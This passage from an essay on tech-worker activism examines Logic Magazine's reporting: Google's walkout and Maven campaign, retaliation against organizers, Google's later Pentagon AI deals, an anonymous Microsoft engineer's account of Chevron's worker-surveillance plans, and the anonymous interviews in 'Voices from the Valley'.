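- a clear, safe and anonymous way to report sexual misconduct
- a chief diversity officer who answers directly to the chief executive, and an employee representative on the board

Google soon ended forced arbitration for sexual harassment and assault, and after employees kept campaigning, it ended the practice for all disputes with staff. Tech Policy Press' *Google Employees Push Back on Government Surveillance Contracts* notes that Google did not meet several other demands. It did not put an employee representative on the board, which was the only demand that would have given workers a formal say in what the company builds.

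Tarnoff contrasts this walkout with the one in 2017. Google invited one of the core organizers to meet three senior women executives beforehand, but the organizer refused. Tarnoff concedes in an endnote, however, that the walkout was too short to hurt the company financially. Like the Maven letter, it worked by showing how many people were angry.

The walkout may also have been legally safer than a protest about a product. *Labor battles at Google* (2020), a set of slides, explains that American labor law protects employees who act together to improve their pay and working conditions. A Pentagon contract is less clearly a matter of working conditions than harassment is, so employees who object to what their company makes may have less protection if it fires them.

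### Retaliation and the argument over open letters

In April 2019 two of the walkout's main organizers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, posted a letter describing retaliation by their managers. Both had left Google by the end of July. That November the New York Times reported that Google had hired a consulting firm known for fighting unions. Google fired five organizers before the end of the year. It also restricted the flow of internal information and cut back the meetings where staff could question executives.

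This is a serious problem for Tarnoff's argument, because he had named those same forums and meetings as reasons organizing succeeded at Google. Managers who fear losing engineers may make concessions, but they may also prefer to fire a few organizers and make it harder for the rest to find each other. In the interview with Leonard, Logic's editors pointed out that many of the movement's leaders were women of color and trans people, who were more likely to be fired and would find it harder to get another job. Engineers on average had what Tarnoff called "substantial labor market power," but some of the people taking the biggest risks had less of it.

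In December 2020 Google forced out Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. More than 2,600 of her colleagues signed a protest letter, according to Tech Policy Press. A year later, in an editorial in Logic's issue 15, Abdurahman argued that the letter had gravely misunderstood the politics of AI. Abdurahman compared it to the Franck Report of June 1945, in which Manhattan Project scientists urged the American government not to drop the atomic bomb on Japan. In Abdurahman's view, the scientists should have taken what they knew to the public and built a mass movement, but they waited until the last moment and then appealed to the conscience of a government that was never going to listen. Abdurahman wanted workers, tenants and technologists to organize together and share ways of refusing harmful technology or limiting its damage.

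The disagreement with Tarnoff is narrower than it looks, because he does not think that letters work by moral persuasion either. In his account, the Maven letter mattered because it showed managers how many employees they had upset, and because an organized campaign stood behind it. The Franck comparison also fits the Gebru letter better than the Maven letter. Google's employees opposed Maven while the contract was small and the company could still withdraw easily, but by the time of the Gebru letter Google had already acted, and the signatures did not get her job back.

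Abdurahman is more persuasive on who should be involved. A campaign that depends on engineers' market value leaves out the people the technology is used on, and it stops when the engineers lose interest. But the editorial does not explain how a mass movement would make Google change a product, whereas Tarnoff at least offers a mechanism. In a postscript to the same editorial, Tarnoff moved somewhat closer to Abdurahman's position, writing that the debate about technology was missing "the people whose lives are being reordered" by it.

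Logic also published an interview in which a speaker identified as "MW", probably Whittaker, defended public protest as a last resort. She said outsiders see the open letter or the angry tweet, but not the many earlier failed attempts to get an institution to act. She added that tech companies have every incentive to protect the person whose algorithm will make them a great deal of money. This complicates Tarnoff's mechanism, because being expensive to lose can also shield someone from accountability, as in Google's treatment of Rubin.

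### Maven and Google since 2018

Google's withdrawal did not stop Maven, though the campaign changed which company built it and may have slowed the program for a while. Palantir, whose employees TWC had tried to reach with its 2017 protest, became the main supplier of Maven's software. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year deal to extend the system to thousands of users at five military commands. By September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel were using it, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In November, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported that Poland had bought it too.

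Google did not stay out of military work either. Under Project Nimbus it supplies cloud and AI tools to Israel, including the Israeli military. In April 2024 it fired dozens of employees after sit-ins at its offices against the contract. In February 2025 it removed from its AI principles the promise not to build weapons. In April 2026 it agreed to supply AI for classified military work, which the engineers' boycott had blocked eight years earlier.

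*我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) summarizes a BBC report on the terms of that deal. The Pentagon may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose. The contract also says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control, which could allow both if the oversight counts as appropriate. Google said it reviews such contracts against its AI principles, which now call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind in October 2026, said Google seemed to have no power to veto how the Pentagon uses its AI.

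*‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director also resigned in June, saying that management had lost its moral compass. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned in October. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she had stopped working the day after Google announced the deal and had used sick leave and holiday until she resigned. These were individual refusals of the kind imagined in the Never Again pledge, and they came after Google had signed the deal.

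Alex Turner tried to prevent the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he recounts trying to build "internal cost for Google", which is almost exactly Tarnoff's mechanism. He took his case to Jeff Dean, one of the company's most senior AI scientists, and then messaged the chief executive directly, but Google signed anyway. This is an imperfect test of the argument, since much of Turner's effort went into persuading powerful people and he had nothing like the thousands of signatures against Maven. But it suggests that an unhappy and highly skilled researcher has little leverage alone.

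Conditions for organizers have also worsened since 2018. Tech workers can no longer count on finding another job quickly. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Pentagon named eight companies, including OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, in its agreements on AI for classified networks. An engineer who leaves Google over military work therefore has fewer alternatives. In These Times cites an estimate that the five biggest military and intelligence contracts awarded to major tech companies between 2019 and 2022 were worth more than $62 billion in total. A company that gave up work on that scale would lose far more than Google lost by letting a $9 million contract lapse.

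Employees have kept organizing, though In These Times describes them as a small fraction of the workforce. Hossam Nasr helped start No Azure for Apartheid, a group at Microsoft that opposed the company's cloud services for the Israeli military. In October 2024 he organized a vigil on campus for Palestinians killed in Gaza, and Microsoft fired him the next day. In September 2025 the company cut off an Israeli military unit's access to some of its services, after the Guardian reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. As with Maven, the employees' campaign coincided with bad press, and it is hard to know how much either would have achieved alone.

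## What tech workers told Logic anonymously

Tarnoff withheld the identity of Kim, his main source on the Maven campaign, and Logic did the same for the engineers who described life inside Microsoft and Amazon. These workers had good reason to stay anonymous, because tech companies use nondisclosure agreements to keep staff quiet. Publishers Weekly's review of *Voices from the Valley*, Logic's book of interviews, calls this obstacle the "wall of the NDA". People who criticized their employer openly could also lose their jobs. In April 2020 Amazon fired two office workers who had helped lead its climate campaign and had criticized its treatment of warehouse staff.

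The editors also thought anonymity would correct a bias in the press. In a passage quoted in The Nation's *The Hidden Workers of Silicon Valley*, Tarnoff and Weigel wrote that only people at the top could talk to the media, which "reinforced the idea that they spoke for everyone."

### A Microsoft engineer in the oil fields

JS Tan, then a software engineer at Microsoft, published "Oil Is the New Data" in November 2019 under the name "Zero Cool". Tan had gone to Kazakhstan to help the oil company Tengizchevroil adopt Microsoft's technology. Tengizchevroil is a joint venture of Chevron, ExxonMobil, the Kazakh state oil company and a subsidiary of Russia's Lukoil. In 2017 Microsoft had signed a seven-year deal to become Chevron's main cloud computing provider.

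Fabiani (2019), in *Microsoft employee reveals worrying information about the company's partnership with Chevron*, summarized the technical part of the essay. Sensors in the wells produce more than a terabyte of data a day, and Microsoft provides the servers and the tools to analyze it. One use is finding new deposits. A survey crew sends sound waves into the ground and times their reflections, and geophysicists can then spend months interpreting the resulting map. Microsoft's computer vision software, which picks out patterns in images, marks the geological features automatically. In an extract reproduced in beSpacific's *Oil is the New Data*, Tan objected that tech companies present themselves as leaders in sustainability while helping oil companies produce more oil.

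But the Chevron managers Tan met most wanted to discuss monitoring their workers. According to Business Insider's *An anonymous Microsoft engineer appears to have written a chilling account* (2019), they proposed using AI to analyze video from the oil field's existing cameras, detect "suspicious activity" and identify the worker responsible. They also wanted to use the GPS trackers on trucks because they believed drivers were stealing equipment to sell. A model that could detect unusual driving would also have let them monitor drivers' productivity, routes and bathroom breaks. One manager said it would be nice to know what workers were doing, "if they are doing anything at all."

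Fabiani reports that a manager eventually justified the surveillance as a way to improve safety, which is also how the companies explain such technology in public. In an article about the Chevron deal, Microsoft described engineers in Houston monitoring drill sensors to help keep people safe. In a later Microsoft customer story, a Chevron manager said that a system using cameras, sensors, robots and drones improved "worker safety and productivity". Tengizchevroil (TCO) made similar claims about its own digital projects in *Digital Transformation at TCO Becomes a Driver of Sustainable and Safe Production* (2026). The safety claims may well be true, since the same cameras can record both accidents and thefts. But none of these statements mentions the suspicion that workers steal or do nothing, which started the conversation in Tan's account.

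Other sources support much of the essay. Microsoft's article also says the cables inside Chevron's wells produce up to a terabyte of data a day, and that Chevron's expansion in Kazakhstan could generate more data than all its North American refineries. Greenpeace (2020) found that cloud and AI services were helping companies find and extract oil and gas. Drilled, a climate news outlet, reported that Microsoft was working with the fossil fuel industry on tools that monitor workers to cut costs.

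The meeting is harder to check because the only account comes from one attendee. The essay gave no dates, and Microsoft, Chevron and ExxonMobil had not responded to it when Business Insider published its story. The managers' proposals also don't show that anyone built the system. A second attendee's account or a document would do more to confirm what happened than more reports about the industry in general.

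### What readers did not know about Zero Cool

Tan has since put his name to the essay, and the notes to *The Dirty Alliance Between Tech and the Oil Industry*, an April 2025 episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, credit it to him. He told Lansing (2026), in *How to Seize the Means of Tech Production*, that he was already organizing inside Microsoft before the 2019 trip. The week he was preparing his presentation for Chevron, Amazon employees published an open letter demanding that their company act on climate change.

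This makes the essay easier to trust, because people can now question its author and he has stood by the story for years. But he was not a neutral witness. According to Collective Action in Tech's *Against Tech Oligarchy*, he helped organize open letters and internal protests against Microsoft's work for immigration enforcement, the Pentagon and oil companies. By Redwine's account, he had also been working for a while on Collective Action in Tech, the protest archive that Tarnoff helps maintain. Logic described him as "a software engineer working at Microsoft". Mentioning his organizing might have identified him, but leaving it out meant readers could not take his commitments into account. Those commitments are no reason to think he invented the meeting, but they probably affected which parts of the trip he thought worth reporting.

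Redwine's pseudonym may not have protected him for long. He told Lansing that he was "experiencing some heat" over the essay when he invited her to contribute to the archive. He later left the industry and is now doing a doctorate at MIT on cloud computing in the United States and China. Holly Alpine, another former Microsoft employee, criticized the company's oil contracts in The Atlantic under her own name, with help from Psst (*Microsoft's Hypocrisy on AI*). Microsoft and Chevron have since grown closer. Blum (2026) reported in *How Chevron became the AI darling of Big Oil* that Chevron would build gas-fired power in West Texas for Microsoft's data centers, enough to supply more than two million homes.

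Tan and Redwine later supported a secret union drive at Twitter. At the launch of their book, recorded in the Engelberg Center's *Book Event*, Redwine said Elon Musk laid off 80 percent of the staff after buying the company and froze the code base when he heard workers were organizing a strike. She and Tan had been following what they call the recognition playbook, in which workers recruit a majority, win an election or the employer's recognition, and only then bargain for anything concrete. After it failed in several more campaigns, they began to doubt that it could work against hostile employers.

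*Against Tech Oligarchy* (Tan and Redwine, 2026) tells the history of the movement up to that point, including the backlash from executives. In *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (Blanc, 2026), Tan says that unrest among their own employees pushed many employers to the right, and that they singled out AI ethics teams and content moderators for layoffs. He also blames higher interest rates, which made companies less willing to spend on salaries and perks. It is hard to tell how much of the change each cause explains. The writer Doctorow (2026) called the book a superb analysis in *JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine's "Against Tech Oligarchy"*. Tarnoff also endorsed it, but he is Tan's colleague and so not an independent judge.

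### An engineer who expected little from engineers

Tan wrote as an organizer, but the security engineer who speaks in Logic Magazine's *Inside the Whale* (2020) had refused to sign any of the open letters at Amazon. The engineer worked at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, and said it brought in about 70 percent of Amazon's operating profit.

The engineer describes some things that Amazon would be unlikely to announce. Sales staff ask customers about the security of their data centers, then say Amazon's is two levels better. Amazon counts military veterans as a diversity category and deliberately recruits them. It realized only after buying Ring, which makes doorbell cameras, how much data it now had about the people coming to customers' front doors, and there was "gleeful" discussion of what to do with it. However, the engineer wasn't involved in the Ring purchase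 and was repeating what others had said.

Logic's interviewer asked why Amazon had seen less organizing than Google. The engineer gave three reasons:

- Amazon's internal communication tools were among the worst of any large company, with no internal social network, so it was hard to find out what colleagues were discussing. The engineer thought this was indifference on management's part, not a plan to stop people organizing.
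- A good engineer who left Google had dozens of employers nearby to choose from. In Seattle there was Microsoft and not much else, so people were more afraid of losing their jobs.
- Amazon's employees were more likely to have families, which made them less willing to take risks.

The first two reasons fit Tarnoff's view that the Maven campaign's success depended on Google's open forums and on engineers who could easily leave. But the second cannot explain everything, because Microsoft's employees were in much the same local job market and still protested against contracts with immigration enforcement and oil companies. The third sounds plausible, but the engineer called it a statistical fact without giving any statistics.

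The engineer estimated that Amazon had about 80,000 corporate employees and that fewer than 2,000 of them, or 2.5 percent, had taken part in discussions about organizing. This is one person's guess, and the same person said such discussions were hard to find at Amazon. It is also unclear whether the estimate includes people who signed a letter but never joined a discussion. Even if the estimate is right, low participation does not prove that engineers were powerless, because only about 5 percent of Google's employees had signed the letter against Maven.

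The engineer called it "ludicrous" to look to Amazon's corporate staff for hope, and expected change to come from people who had to organize to survive, including warehouse workers, factory workers in China and people doing piecework on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. But the engineer also said that many AWS employees would rather quit than hand data to the National Security Agency (NSA), and that they were among the smartest people there. Amazon, the engineer added, had not expected so much opposition when it put a former NSA chief on its board. Tarnoff's argument depends on employees like these, who are hard to replace and ready to leave. The engineer may have been too pessimistic, or may have doubted that these colleagues would actually quit.

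On mobility, at least, events have moved in the engineer's direction, since the worry about finding another job is no longer confined to Seattle.

### Seven interviews

In October 2020, Logic and FSG Originals published *Voices from the Valley*, a collection of seven anonymous interviews edited by Tarnoff and Weigel. *Demystifying Tech* (Marz, 2020) lists the speakers as a startup founder, a technical writer, an engineer, a data scientist, a "storyteller" who works in public relations, a cook, and a massage therapist. Only the engineer, who used to work at Google, names an employer.

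The cook grew up in West Oakland and helped form a union at work. Managers who had spoken to the kitchen staff "like peasants" began to treat them like people even before the union won its contract. Afterwards, colleagues who had never come to a meeting complained that the raise could have been bigger. The cook remembered meeting a tech worker who turned out to be a contractor too, and concluded that many tech workers were now "feeling like us." The cook's account supports Tarnoff's claim that cafeteria campaigns brought service and tech workers together, and it comes from a service worker, whereas his essay relied mostly on office staff. But that tech worker was already a contractor, so the shared experience of insecure work may have mattered more than the campaign.

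The technical writer said that her colleagues regarded her job as nontechnical. She slipped troubleshooting advice into product documentation when the marketing team wasn't looking, because marketing preferred not to draw attention to problems. She also said that an employer fired her shortly after she told her boss she was pregnant. Because she does not name the company, readers cannot test this serious accusation by asking for the company's side of the story or finding out whether other women there had the same experience.

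The data scientist thought the excitement about AI was misguided but admitted that it made his services easier to sell. This is among the more believable statements in the book, since people seldom invent admissions that make them look worse. He expected power in the industry to stay concentrated and saw no solution except high taxes and a basic income.

Reviewers mostly liked the book. Marz read it in one sitting and compared it to *Working*, Studs Terkel's 1974 collection of interviews with Americans about their jobs. The Nation's reviewer found the interviews more insightful than the usual praise of founders, but thought they did not quite convey an overall message. Jacobin's *Voices From the Valley Is a Snapshot of the Tech Industry* (2020) emphasized that workers' resistance persists.

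Tarnoff and Weigel wrote that the book "aspires to be representative" and is not exhaustive. The publisher went further in its blurb, reproduced in Los Angeles Public Library's *Voices from the Valley*, and promised a "comprehensive view". Even "representative" is generous, because five of the seven speakers have white-collar jobs and none is a janitor, guard, driver, warehouse worker, content moderator or data labeler, although Logic's editors counted such people as tech workers. The editors probably meant that the book covers several levels of the industry's hierarchy, which it does.

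### Interviews and workers' inquiry

Dee (2026) was harsher in *Building Epistemic Capacity*, an essay in the Marxist magazine Cosmonaut, and called *Voices from the Valley* one of several "halting starts" at workers' inquiry. In a workers' inquiry, workers research working conditions, or help to, so that they can organize. Marx drafted a questionnaire for this purpose, and Italian Marxists later used the method to study Fiat's factories.

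Dee makes the remark without arguing for it, but the book does fall short of the standard set elsewhere in the essay. Dee wants workers to produce knowledge themselves through inquiry, so that they can develop their own solutions. Tarnoff and Weigel asked the questions themselves and published the answers for general readers. The criticism is fair only if they were attempting an inquiry, and they stated a more modest aim, which was to let people other than executives be heard.

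Dee's essay also raises a problem that applies more directly to Logic's interviews, which is that workers may generalize from their own experience. It cites two historians of workers' inquiry on a 1947 pamphlet by an American car worker, who slipped from describing his own experience into speaking for everyone in his factory. The Amazon engineer does the same when explaining what most people at the company read, care about and want from life. Insiders are good sources on meetings they attended, but they may know little about tens of thousands of colleagues.

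The organizers of Turkopticon, an organization of Mechanical Turk workers, started by reading academic research on their own conditions, much of which portrayed them as unskilled people earning $2 or $3 an hour. They realized that a browser plugin used to track wages was making their hourly pay look lower than it was. When they surveyed fellow workers, they found that a bigger concern was "mass rejections", in which a client refuses a whole batch of finished tasks and does not pay for them. Turkopticon's campaign came to focus less on poverty and more on recognition and dignity.

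The survey compared one worker's complaint with those of many others and gave respondents something to organize around, neither of which Logic's interviews could do. A similar survey at AWS could have tested the engineer's figure of 2,000, but it would have been less useful for finding out what managers said in a meeting in Kazakhstan, where the only workers present were a few from Microsoft.

Involving workers is also difficult. The Turkopticon interview comes from *Notes Towards a Digital Workers' Inquiry*, a book by the Capacitor Collective, and Dee counts 18 academics, researchers or graduate students among its 27 contributors. A larger share of Logic's book consists of people describing their own jobs, though they did not choose the questions.
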